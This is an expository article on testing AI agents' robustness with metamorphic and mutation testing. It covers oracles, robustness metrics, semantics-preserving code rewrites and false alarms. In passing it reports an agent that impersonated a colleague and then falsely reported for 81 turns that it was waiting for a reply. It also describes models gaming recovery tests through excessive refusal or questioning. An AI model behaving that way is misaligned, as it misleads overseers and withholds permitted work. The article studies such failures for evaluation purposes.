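# Testing the robustness of AI agents with mutation and metamorphic methods

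## AI agents, mutation testing and metamorphic testing

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, together with the software and tools it uses to act over several steps. It may search a database, edit files, send messages or steer a robot. An agent is robust to a kind of change in its instructions, tools, surroundings or code if it still does its task after that change. Two methods for testing robustness come from ordinary software engineering and are much older than language models. Metamorphic testing runs a program on an original input and on a version altered in a known way, then compares the results. Mutation testing puts a small mistake in the program and checks whether the existing tests detect it. When applied to agents, metamorphic testing mostly evaluates the agent itself, while mutation testing mostly evaluates its developers' tests.

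### The agent loop

Suppose a customer asks an airline's booking agent for the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Denver on Friday. The agent's model only receives and produces text, so it relies on ordinary software, called the scaffold (or "harness"), to search the airline's database and carry out other actions. The scaffold builds a prompt from the airline's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's request. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a flight search with two cities and a date. The scaffold runs the search, adds the list of flights to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop continues through holding a seat and taking payment, until the model replies without calling a tool or the scaffold reaches its step limit. The sequence of actions and observations in one run is called a trajectory.

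A test result therefore reflects the model and the scaffold together, as the AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents after each update, further divides the agent into prompt, tools, model and the control logic that connects them. Strictly speaking, changing any of these makes a different agent. Anthropic also distinguishes an agent's report from its results. For example, the trajectory may end with a message that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

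Each call to the model includes the earlier steps of the run, so one altered observation can change everything after it. Suppose the search tool returns the same flights in a different order and the model picks another one. The held seat, the price and the message to the customer then all concern that flight, and all go into the next prompt. A conventional program processes an odd input with fixed code, whereas an agent's model generates every later step partly from that input.

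An agent's error can take a long time to become visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to message a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company chat to get the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Across 95 failed runs of several systems, they put the median origin of the error at 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between that origin and the visible symptom at 67% of the run's length. These figures are rough because a language model annotated the runs.

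Deliberate changes can also have delayed effects. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, altered premises, data and intermediate claims in multi-turn science problems, and found that the effect could stay hidden for several turns before it surfaced and spread. *AgentDiff* (2026) reports a milder delay when a task is reworded. Across 1,800 runs of a mid-sized open model, rewrites that affected the task's meaning-bearing words changed the first step about as much as changes to presentation alone, and the two differed only from the second step onward. The difference was small, with the disturbance from the meaning-bearing rewrites reaching about 0.17 of a step further.

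A tester cannot edit a line in the log of a finished run and infer what the agent would have done, because the later steps in the log respond to a situation that no longer exists. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran the clean and altered versions of each problem separately and live. But live runs also diverge when nothing has been altered. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a single differing token (a word or piece of a word) shifts the probabilities of all the tokens that follow, and through them the tool calls and sometimes the outcome. Setting the model to always pick its most likely token delays this divergence but doesn't prevent it. A difference between two runs is therefore weak evidence that the alteration caused it, so the tester has to run each version repeatedly.

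### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Every test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the result is correct. The oracle is often a list of expected answers, but for many programs nobody has such a list, or making one would take as much work as solving the problem again. This is called the oracle problem. It arises with large numerical simulations and with route planners on big maps, where checking that a path is the shortest may mean searching for a shorter one.

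The oracle problem is severe for AI agents. Bhardwaj notes that there is often no single correct output, only a range of acceptable behaviours. Even a written-down oracle can be wrong. Anthropic reports that *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service, marked its model Opus 4.5 as failing a flight-booking problem when the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

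Metamorphic testing gets around a missing oracle by checking a relation between two results instead of checking either result alone. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, give the sine function as the standard example. Few people could say offhand whether a program that returns −0.5365 for sin(12) is right. But for every x,

sin(x) = sin(π − x).

The tester runs the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compares the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without knowing the correct output for either input.

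Suppose a program for the sine wrongly stops after two terms of the series and computes x − x³/6. For x = 1 it returns 0.8333, which looks plausible because the true value is 0.8415. For π − 1 it returns 0.5046, which violates the relation sin(π − x) = sin x. However, a program that returns twice the sine satisfies the relation for every x, as does one that always returns zero. A violation proves a fault if the relation really holds for the task, but agreement proves much less, since both answers may be wrong in the same way.

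The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998). They noted that testers discard the tests a program passes, and proposed assuming that the program still has a bug and building new tests from the passed ones. In one of their examples, a program searches for a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It halves the list at each step, but a bug makes it skip one element whenever it moves to the right half. It correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The new tests search for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which must then be in fifth and seventh place, but the program reports that neither is in the list. Another of their relations applies to the route planner, since on a map without one-way streets the shortest distance from A to B must equal that from B to A.

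Every metamorphic test starts with a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the result should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a stated way. The tester takes an existing input (the source test), transforms it into a second one (the follow-up test), runs both and checks whether the results follow the rule. The rule need not be an equality. For example, Segura and colleagues cite the rule that adding a keyword to a search engine query should never increase the number of results.

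One relation can be used to test any number of inputs, which is useful for language models because labelled answers are scarce. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reports about 560,000 such tests on three models, using 36 relations for language tasks such as sentiment analysis. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, but when the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real errors. In the others, for example, a paraphrase had changed the meaning or two different answers were both acceptable. Unlike the sine relation, which is a theorem, the rule that a paraphrase should not change the answer has to be judged for each paraphrase.

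### Mutation testing

Mutation testing takes a program that passes all its tests and evaluates how good those tests are. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) is one of mutation testing's founding papers, but the idea dates from a student paper that Lipton wrote in 1971.

Suppose the airline charges a fee for heavy bags, and its program contains the condition "if weight > 23, add the fee". A mutation operator, a rule for making one kind of small change, replaces "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". This produces the mutant "if weight ≥ 23, add the fee". The test suite contains one test, which checks that the program adds the fee for a 30 kg bag. Both the original and the mutant add it, so the test passes on both and the mutant survives. The tester then adds a test for a bag of exactly 23 kg, which should travel free. The original adds no fee but the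 mutant does, so the new test fails on the mutant and kills it.

The mutant survived because no test checked the boundary, which was a real gap in the suite. In practice, a tool generates hundreds of mutants and runs the whole suite against each. The mutation score is the share of mutants the suite kills, excluding those that no test could kill because they behave exactly like the original. Jia and Harman (2011) explain in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* that the tester adds tests for the survivors to try to bring the score to 1.

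Why should a suite that catches such trivial slips be any good at catching real bugs? The originators' argument rests on two assumptions, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, set out formally. One is that competent programmers write programs that are either correct or close to correct. Let P be the program, f the function it should compute and D the set of test inputs. The tests must satisfy two conditions:

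- P(x) = f(x) for every x in D;
- every program Q close to P either computes the same function as P, or gives Q(x) ≠ P(x) for some x in D.

Any close alternative that behaves differently from P then disagrees with P on some test where P is right, so that alternative is wrong. Therefore, if any program in the neighbourhood is correct, P is.

The neighbourhood is far too large to search, so the argument also relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests which expose simple errors also tend to expose complex ones. Jia and Harman report some evidence for this from experiments by Offutt, in which tests written to kill single-change mutants also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes. Those experiments used a few very small programs, and the result does not automatically apply to an agent whose behaviour depends on a page of English. Nobody has a good definition of a "small"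 change to a prompt. Deleting one sentence may have no effect, or it may remove the prompt's only safeguard.

### The flight-booking agent under both tests

In a metamorphic test of the flight-booking agent, the tester rewords the original request, called the original task. "The cheapest direct flight from Boston to Denver on Friday" becomes "On Friday I need to get from Boston to Denver, nonstop, at the lowest fare". This deliberate change is called a perturbation. It is meaning-preserving because the same outcome still counts as correct. If the agent books the right flight for the original wording but a connecting flight for the new one, it fails the test.

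The tester compares only the final bookings, so the agent may word its messages differently or search twice instead of once without failing the test. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), a set of tests with varied requests and failing tools, defines two task descriptions as a metamorphic pair if they should lead to the same final state of the system. Its travel test looks up the reservation record and checks that the status is "confirmed" and that the passenger is the expected one. Testers can also check inequalities. Adding "direct flights only" to a request for the cheapest flight should not lower the fare. If it does, the agent missed a cheaper flight the first time or broke the new condition.

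In a mutation test, the tester changes the agent and keeps the request the same. Bhardwaj notes that an agent's "source code" includes its prompt, its tool settings and its choice of model, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, mutate such definitions systematically. If the prompt contains the rule "confirm before paying", for example, a mutant could be the same agent with that rule deleted. Such a rule is realistic, since the airline policy in *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, requires the agent to list the details and obtain an explicit yes before it changes any booking.

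A test like the reservation check above would probably miss the deletion. The simulated customer wants the flight, so if the agent pays without asking, the record still shows a confirmed reservation in the right name and the test passes. To catch the deletion, the tester can script a customer who says no on hearing the price, then check that no charge or reservation exists. The tester can also search the trajectory for a payment that comes before the customer's yes. A good test should fail once the rule is gone, but it may still pass because the model may have learned in training to ask before paying. A surviving mutant can therefore mean that the test is weak or that the change did not affect the agent's behavior.

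An unchanged result therefore has opposite meanings in the two tests. It is evidence in the agent's favor if the agent makes the same booking after the tester rewords the request, but if the suite still passes after the tester deletes the rule, that is evidence against the suite, or at least a reason to look more closely.

### What a tester can alter

The request and the prompt are only two of the places where a tester can make a change. The table gives an example for each place, mostly from the same airline.

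| Altered part | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Cheapest" becomes "lowest fare" | Same booking |
| Documents the agent reads | The fare rules gain a paragraph about pets | Same booking |
| Tool descriptions | The search tool's "destination" field becomes "arrival city" | Same booking |
| Tool replies | The flight search times out once | A retry, then the same booking |
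| Surroundings | The "Pay" button moves to another part of the web page | Same booking |
| Code the agent works on | Variables in the fare calculator get new names before a coding agent repairs it | The repair passes the same tests |
| The agent's own definition | "Confirm before paying" disappears from the prompt | The developers' tests fail |

Altering one part at a time lets the tester trace a rise in failures to its source. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) does this for tool documents, user requests and tool replies, with a separate set of alterations for each. Making a tool fail on purpose is called fault injection, and a test that does this cannot always fairly require the agent to make the same booking. Gupta distinguishes faults that a retry can overcome, such as a brief timeout, from faults that it cannot, such as a suspended account. When a retry cannot help, the best an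 agent can do is report that it made no booking.

The measured failure rate also depends on how the tester picks the changes. Lyu and colleagues applied theirs by rules fixed in advance and not tuned against the agent under test. Adversarial testing instead searches the permitted changes for those that harm the agent's performance most. If an agent handles nineteen of twenty rewordings and fails on one, testing all twenty under fixed rules gives a 5% failure rate, while an adversarial search that finds the failing one can make the agent fail every time.

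## Stating what the agent should be robust to

The claim "this booking agent is robust" is untestable because it leaves out what might change and how much of a drop in performance is acceptable. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) defines a target as robust to a modifier if no change to the modifier within a stated domain moves the target by more than a stated tolerance. For the booking agent, the target could be the share of customers who get the right flight, the modifier the wording of their requests, the domain a list of, say, twenty rewordings, and the tolerance a drop of five percentage points.

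This definition covers every change in the domain, so it has no place for how common each one is. A test that reports an average needs that as well. A claim about an agent's robustness is therefore incomplete until it fixes four things:

- the set of changes;
- how often the tester draws each one;
- what has to stay the same;
- how to measure the loss.

How often faults occur can matter as much as which faults are included. In Gupta's fault-injection tests, each tool call has a 5–10% chance of failing at the lightest setting. If faults occur independently at 5% per call, an agent that makes five calls encounters at least one fault in 23% of its runs, while an agent that makes twenty calls does so in 64%. The same setting is therefore much harsher on long tasks and on agents that check their work with an extra call.

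Testers usually require the final state of the system to stay the same or, if the task is a question, the answer. An agent that books the wrong flight, cancels it and books the right one leaves a correct reservation, but the customer may also be charged a cancellation fee, so the tester has to specify whether the final state includes charges. Testers can also set requirements for the trajectory, such as no payment before the customer agrees, or limit resource use, because an agent may make five times as many searches to reach the right booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores outcomes, trajectories and resource use separately when comparing repeated runs of one agent.

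### Measuring the loss

Let s₀ be an agent's success rate on the original tasks, s(δ) its success rate after the change δ, and p(δ) the share of tests that use δ. The agent's average success rate on altered tasks, s̄, is the sum of p(δ) · s(δ) over all the changes. Testers commonly report one of these numbers:

average degradation = s₀ − s̄

success ratio = s̄ / s₀

worst-case degradation = the largest value of s₀ − s(δ) for any δ in the set

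Suppose that two booking agents face four changes, none of which affects the right booking. The success rates are made up.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 90% | 40% |
| Request reworded | 85% | 30% |
| Flight list reordered | 80% | 28% |
| Search field renamed | 75% | 28% |
| Paragraph about pets added to the fare rules | 48% | 26% |

If the four changes are equally common, Agent A averages 72% on altered tasks and Agent B averages 28%. A loses 18 points and B loses 12, so B looks more robust by the absolute drop. But A keeps 80% of its original success rate and B keeps 70%, so A looks more robust by the ratio.

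Whether to use points or the ratio depends on the question. An airline that wants to know how many more customers will get a wrong booking should count points, since A produces 18 extra failures per hundred requests. Points are a poor guide to how much of an agent's ability depends on the original form of the task, because a weak agent has few points to lose, and one that never succeeds has a degradation of zero. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of teaching a simulated robot arm one task after another. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered the weakest method's success rate by 1.6 points, the smallest loss of the eight, but that method averaged only 7% with the original instructions. The best method lost 8 points from 78%. The ratio reverses the order, because the best method kept about 90% of its success rate and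 the weakest kept 77%.

The ratio, however, becomes unstable when the original success rate is low. In *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi-K3 fell from 32% to 23% on one benchmark and Qwen3.8-Max from 12% to 7.1%, so Qwen lost fewer points but a larger share of its success (41% against 28%). But Qwen's 12% was three tasks out of 25, each run once. With one success fewer on the original tasks, its relative loss would have been 11%, and with one more it would have been 56%. Rabanser and colleagues also cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better on altered tasks. Because the cap removes chance gains but not chance losses, an agent that the changes don't affect at all will average slightly below 1.

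Changing only the frequencies can also reverse a ranking. If 70% of the altered tasks are rewordings and each of the other changes makes up 10%, Agent A loses 10.2 points and Agent B loses 10.8, so A is now also ahead on points. In the worst case, the paragraph about pets, A loses 42 points and B only 14. B also keeps a larger share of its original success in that case, 65% against 53%. A tester who reports a worst case over many tasks should also say whether the same change was used for every task or the worst change was chosen separately for each one. Choosing separately gives a loss at least as large, and often much larger.

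A tester may want something between the average and the worst case, namely that most changes do little harm. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, define this for changes to the agent's own model, such as added noise or the removal of some of its internal units. They work with expected reward, but the condition carries over to success rates. An agent is probabilistically robust if

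Pr[s(δ) ≥ s̄ − ε] ≥ 1 − β.

An agent meets the probabilistic condition if a randomly drawn change has at most probability β of putting it more than ε below its average. If no change in the set does so, the agent is uniformly robust. If all the changes are equally likely, Agent A meets the probabilistic condition for ε = 15 points and β = 25%, since only the paragraph about pets puts it more than 15 points below its 72% average. Agent B is uniformly robust for ε = 2 points.

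This definition compares an agent's performance with its average on altered tasks. An agent that drops from 90% to zero under every change never falls below that average, so it counts as perfectly robust. Replacing s̄ with s₀ fixes this.

### Staying the same, changing and recovering

None of the four changes in the table alters the correct booking, but testers also make changes that should. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which applied ideas from metamorphic testing to language models, distinguishes invariance tests, where the result should stay the same, from directional expectation tests, where it should change in a stated way. Rewording the request belongs in an invariance test. Changing "Friday" to "Saturday" belongs in a directional expectation test, because the booking should move one day later while the route and the passenger's name stay the same.

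An agent needs both kinds of test because it can easily pass an invariance test by ignoring its input. A booking agent that picks the cheapest direct flight on Friday, whatever the user asks for, will correctly handle every paraphrase of a request for that flight. Freiesleben and Grote call robustness trivial in such a case, since the modifier (here, the wording) has no causal influence on the target (the agent's choice of flight).

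Robot controllers can seem robust to paraphrase because their success doesn't always depend on the instruction. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three controllers on four sets of tasks. They gave the robots instructions for a different task in the same scene. If a robot still completed the original task, its success didn't depend on the instruction. Paraphrasing reduced two controllers' success on only one set, the one where all of their success depended on the instruction. Their stability on the other sets is therefore weak evidence that they can cope with new wording.

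Raghavan and colleagues ran invariance and directional tests on the same robots. The best of their eight training methods reached 81% success on the original instructions at the end of training. They then changed the goal by altering one element of an instruction, such as the object to pick up or the place to put it. The robot reached the new goal in 31% of runs and completed the old one in 45%. Some of the new goals may have been beyond the robot's skill, which would explain why it missed them but not why it completed the old ones so often.

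When a change leaves the agent unable to finish without help, the agent should notice the problem and try to recover. If the customer forgets to give a date, for example, the agent should ask for it. The reservation record is a bad oracle for this, because an agent that guesses Friday and happens to be right leaves a correct record. The tester has to look for the question in the trajectory, or do as Xu and colleagues did and have the simulated user supply the missing fact only if the agent asks for it. Similarly, when a tool fails, the tester should look for a retry or an honest report of the failure.

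An agent can also pass tests of recovery by being too cautious. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, accept an admission of ignorance as a correct response to inputs far from a model's training data. By that rule alone, a model that always declines to answer is faultless. Similarly, an agent that asks about every detail would pass every test with a missing date. The tester therefore has to include complete requests and penalize the agent for asking questions about them.

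Robots like those Raghavan and colleagues tested can't ask questions. When an instruction referred to an object that wasn't in the scene, or to a goal the simulator didn't support, the robots started moving anyway in 83–92% of runs, and the best method completed its original task in 51%. The researchers didn't score these runs as successes or failures because the instruction had no valid goal to score against.

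A single score is hard to interpret if it combines results from tests that paraphrase the task, change its dates or leave out facts. A low score could mean that the agent reacts to irrelevant wording, overlooks relevant changes or guesses when facts are missing, and each problem would need a different fix.

### Two readings of a surviving mutant

Mutation testing treats a surviving mutant as a gap in the tests, unless the mutant behaves exactly like the original. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2013), in *Software mutational robustness*, read the same event as a strength of the program. They took the idea from biology, where organisms often keep functioning despite mutations in their genes, and defined

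mutational robustness = mutants that compile and pass every test / all mutants.

Mutational robustness is one minus the mutation score, unless someone first removes the equivalent mutants. If a program's mutational robustness is 37%, its test suite killed 63% of the mutants.

The case for the biological reading is that most tasks have many correct solutions. Quicksort, a common sorting program, splits a list in two and sorts the left part, then the right. A mutant that sorts the right part first isn't strictly equivalent, because its steps run in a different order, but it returns the same sorted list. A test that killed this mutant would have to check the order of the two steps, which the task doesn't require, and might later reject a correct rewrite of the program.

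Schulte and colleagues measured how common such mutants are in 22 programs: 14 pieces of production software, four benchmark programs with unusually thorough tests, and four short sorting programs. They copied, deleted or swapped random statements in the source code and random instructions in the compiled code. On average, 36.8% of the mutants still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

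Mutants can survive simply because the tests are weak. Many of the production programs came with a handful of tests that ran less than half of the code, and a mutation in code that no test runs always survives. Schulte and colleagues therefore mutated only code that the tests ran. They also compared programs by the quality of their tests. On average, 26.7% of mutants survived in the sorting programs, whose tests ran every line, compared with 29.8% in the benchmark programs and 43.7% in the production software. Finally, they examined 35 surviving mutants of one sorting program by hand and found that all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed from the original only in the spaces they printed, and ten only in internal values that never affected the output. They judged that at least 29 of the 35 would pass any test faithful to the program's specification.

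The reply is partly convincing. Weak tests can't explain why a quarter of the mutants survive in programs with such complete tests, but they probably explain part of the 17-point gap between the sorting programs and the production software. When the researchers replaced one sorting program's tests with a bare check that it compiled and ran without crashing, its robustness rose from roughly 26% to 84.8%. The manual inspection covered only one 34-line program, and it relied on the assumption that extra spaces don't matter, which is itself a decision about what has to stay the same.

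Some surviving mutants were better than the original program. The researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 surviving mutants of each. In eight of the programs, at least one mutant happened to repair a planted bug that the existing tests had missed.

Both readings apply to an agent's prompt. The mutant without the rule about confirming before payment may survive because the tests are weak. But if the prompt states the rule in three places, deleting one of them will probably change nothing, and the mutant's survival then reflects the agent's robustness. The pass rate is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone has to check the mutant's behavior by some means other than the test suite, as Schulte and colleagues did by hand.

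### What counts as a small change

People often describe a robust system as one that tolerates small changes. A change can be small in the length of the edit, in how far it moves the meaning, or in its effect on the task, and it can be small in one sense but large in another. Suppose an agent receives the request "Book the cheapest direct flight on Friday if it is refundable", and the cheapest direct flight is refundable.

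| Change | Words changed | Meaning | Right booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If" becomes "unless" | 1 | Reversed | None, where there was one before |
| "Direct" disappears | 1 | Broader | The same, if the cheapest flight of all happens to be direct |
| A story about a cousin's wedding surrounds the request | 150 | The same | The same |

When an edit changes "if" to "unless" in a booking request, an agent that still books the flight has made a serious mistake, even though only one word changed. Deleting "direct" also changes the request, but on some days the agent should still make the same booking. The length of an edit therefore doesn't show whether the agent should act differently. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) makes the same point about language models and looks for a better measure in the model's internal representations. When pairs of sentences differed by equally small edits, patterns in these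 representations still separated changes of meaning from paraphrases on average, but less well when the edit only replaced one name with another. This weakness matters for a booking agent because replacing "Denver" with "Dallas" is such an edit.

Researchers who test image classifiers often count two pictures as similar if their pixels differ by less than a fixed amount, and they require a robust classifier to give similar pictures the same label. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that if chains of such small changes connect all realistic pictures, a classifier that meets this requirement must give them all the same label. For example, a series of small changes can turn a handwritten 2 into a 3. If no single change may alter the label, the classifier must label the 2 and the 3 the same.

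The argument also applies to text if a "small" change means changing one word. "Boston to Denver on Friday" becomes "Boston to Dallas on Friday" and then "Boston to Dallas on Monday". An agent whose booking must never change after a one-word edit would have to book the same flight for everybody. Hornischer suggests that synonymy could be the relevant similarity for language models instead. This avoids the problem only if the synonyms are exact. Loose synonyms also form chains, for example from "cheapest" through "cheap" and "affordable" to "good value", and the right flight for the last may differ from the right flight for the first. Hornischer also considers letting the permitted distance vary from input to input, which is too weak a requirement, and a probabilistic version, which looks more promising.

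Agent testers tend to grade changes by how the request was edited. Gupta's scale runs from 0 to 1 and adds up a weight for each kind of change. Swapping synonyms gives a level of 0.1, adding reordering and distracting text gives 0.2, and adding paraphrases and corrections gives 0.3. Such a scale helps testers repeat a test, but the tester chooses the weights, so they have to run the agents to find out whether failures are more common at 0.3 than at 0.1.

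A small change to an agent's tools may do more damage than a larger one. When Xu and colleagues altered the tools of one agent, the smallest edit, rewriting a tool's description so that it was false, lowered the agent's score by 21 points. Removing a tool or adding one that didn't exist lowered it by about 5. A missing tool is easy to notice, whereas a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error to warn the agent. The comparison is rough because each kind of change had only 19 to 23 tests, and the tests covered different tasks.

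## Checking that an altered task is still the same task

A drop in success after a task is altered counts against the agent only if the test still checks for the right outcome. Suppose a customer asks to reach Denver "by Friday" and the tester's paraphrase says "before Friday". The cheapest flight that fits the original request lands on Friday morning, so the test accepts only that flight. An agent that follows the paraphrase books a Thursday flight and fails. Even if the paraphrase keeps the original meaning, the tester can be at fault, because the test may accept only one of two equally good flights or the expected booking may have been wrong from the start.

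Even a few bad paraphrases matter if the tester is looking for small losses. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, however they are worded. If 5% of the paraphrases accidentally change which booking is correct, and the agent follows the new wording, its measured success falls to 76%. The tester then wrongly reports that rewording reduced the agent's success by four points.

### Code rewrites that look safe

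For code, "the same task" has a strict definition. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrite whole software projects before asking an agent to repair a bug in them. They count two versions of a project as equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same error, have the same external effects, and either both finish or neither does. In Python, several rewrites that look harmless do not meet this definition.

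Changing a + b to b + a is safe for ordinary numbers, but Python also uses the plus sign to join strings, so "Boston" + "Denver" gives "BostonDenver" and the swapped version gives "DenverBoston". Lists behave the same way, and programmers can define what the plus sign does for their own types. Python code often doesn't state a variable's type, so the rewriting tool has to infer it. Mahmud and colleagues swap the two sides only where the tool can establish that both have types for which the order doesn't matter.

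Replacing a "for" loop with explicit calls to the built-in functions iter and next, which together fetch the items one at a time, can also change what a program does. If the module defines its own function called next, perhaps to turn to the next page of results, the rewritten loop calls that function instead. The tool also has to add parentheses when it rewrites "for x in a, b", producing iter((a, b)). The original loop goes through the two items, but iter(a, b) calls a repeatedly until the result equals b.

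Adding code that never runs can still change a program's behavior, because some programs inspect themselves. A function that lists its own local variables will also list a new, unused one. Some Python classes have a fallback for any method they don't define, such as forwarding the call to a remote server. If the tester adds a method called "search" to such a class, meant to be unused, calls to "search" stop reaching the server. Mahmud and colleagues therefore do not alter these classes.

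Such cases are rare, but a single altered project can contain thousands of rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a fault, 3,000 rewrites have a 26% chance of introducing at least one. Earlier studies applied similar rewrites to short, self-contained functions, but in a full project the definition that makes a rewrite unsafe may be in another file.

### What each check of the code establishes

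No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Suppose program A immediately returns 0, while program B first runs an arbitrary program P, discards its output and then returns 0. A and B are equivalent if and only if P finishes. A general equivalence checker could therefore decide whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

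A tester can still justify particular rewrites. Mahmud and colleagues use 14 kinds, each with conditions under which it should be safe, and skip every place where their tool can't confirm those conditions. If every rewrite in a chain is truly equivalent, the final program is also equivalent to the first, whereas a chain of loose synonyms can drift from "cheapest" to "good value".

The conditions may contain mistakes, so the researchers also ran tests. They applied each kind of rewrite at every eligible place in three projects, which have about 43,000 tests between them, and every test kept its original result. Before using an altered project, they checked that its own tests gave the same results as before. They describe this as evidence, not proof, because a test suite covers only some of a program's behavior. For example, if no test joins two strings at a rewritten line, the tests won't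 catch a bad swap there.

A tester can cover more behavior by generating many inputs and comparing the two versions' outputs. If 1,000 random inputs produce no difference, the tester can be 95% confident that the versions differ on at most about 0.3% of the inputs this generator produces. But the generator may never produce the inputs on which the versions differ. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in KernelBench, a benchmark that compares AI-written programs for graphics processors with reference programs. Its random inputs varied the numbers in an array but never the array's shape or its layout in memory, so the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. The inputs also have to affect the output. The function relu(x) returns zero for every negative number, so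 a tester who tries only negative inputs can't tell it from a program that always returns zero.

A human reviewer can notice that a plus sign joins strings even if no test or generated input reaches that line. However, a reviewer can't read thousands of rewrites carefully and may not know about a conflicting definition elsewhere in the project. Manual review is therefore most useful for checking the rewriting rules and a random sample of the places where the tool applied them.

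### Rewording a request

Language has no equivalent of the strict definition, so any rewording of a request might change its meaning. Fixed rules take little compute, are repeatable, and let the tester know exactly what was changed. But they are applied without regard to meaning, so they can still alter it. For example, a rule that deletes one random character can turn "May 15" into "May 1".

A language model can produce much more varied and natural paraphrases, but it can also drop a condition or make one stricter. It can get even a simple instruction wrong. In one of the tests described below, a model asked to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?" changed "capital" to "apitpul".

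A second model can check the paraphrases the first one writes. Suppose ten of 100 paraphrases are bad, and the checker rejects eight of these along with five good ones. Two of the remaining 87 are bad, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 2%. But if the five good paraphrases it rejects are the most unusual ones, the test also becomes easier. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring a model judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people before relying on it. They found that the model judge in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted empty replies as correct when the expected answer was "N/A".

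Human review is slower but can test the meaning directly. Two people can each read the altered request without seeing the original and write down what the agent should do. If their answers differ from each other or from the expected outcome, the paraphrase should be checked again.

### How often the alarm is false

The best evidence on false alarms comes from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the study of about 560,000 tests that Terragni later summarized. The researchers collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMorph. They tested three models that are now old, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two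 things in a text. Simple functions made the alterations for 15 relations, and Hermes 2, itself one of the models under test, made the rest.

The violation rate averaged 18% but ranged from 0% to 80% for individual relations. For the manual check, the researchers drew three violations at random for each combination of model, task and relation. They judged about 62% to be real errors and 38% to be false alarms. Each combination counted equally, so the 38% is an average over combinations, not the share of false alarms among all violations. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a companion paper on the tool, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

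One real error involved a passage in which "cirque" was the name for the place where a glacier forms. The question was which features glaciers form, and the model correctly replied that the passage didn't contain the answer. After the tool added extra spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque". Extra spaces don't change a passage's meaning, so the alarm was justified.

Bad alterations were the most common cause of false alarms. Some changed the input too much, as with "apitpul", and others changed it too little when the answer was supposed to change. Replacing a word with a synonym can be safe for one task and unsafe for another. Changing "tallest building" to "highest building" doesn't change the answer to a question, but changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may rightly raise its rating.

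Other false alarms arose when the tool compared the answers. It treated two free-text answers as equivalent if a small language model gave them a similarity score above 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the tool failed to match "unknown" with an answer that meant the same thing. In naming relations, 24% occurred because both answers were right. For example, Charles II was both the "son" and the "successor" of Charles I. These problems did not arise when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, because the model had to choose one of three fixed labels. Comparing reservation records also avoids matching free text, but the tester still has to know whether more than one record is acceptable.

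Rerunning a test doesn't remove the false alarms that bad alterations cause. The researchers ran every violated test nine more times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real errors occurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms from bad alterations. This makes sense because a garbled question is still garbled when it is rerun, while a model may not repeat its own mistake. A tester who keeps only the failures that occur in every run may therefore get a larger share of bad tests.

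The tests also missed many errors. The model answered the original input wrongly in about 37% of tests, judging by the correct answers supplied with the datasets. The metamorphic relation flagged only about a quarter of these errors. In the rest, the answer to the altered input was usually wrong in the same way. These figures are rough because some of the "wrong" answers were acceptable alternatives.

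### Equivalent mutants

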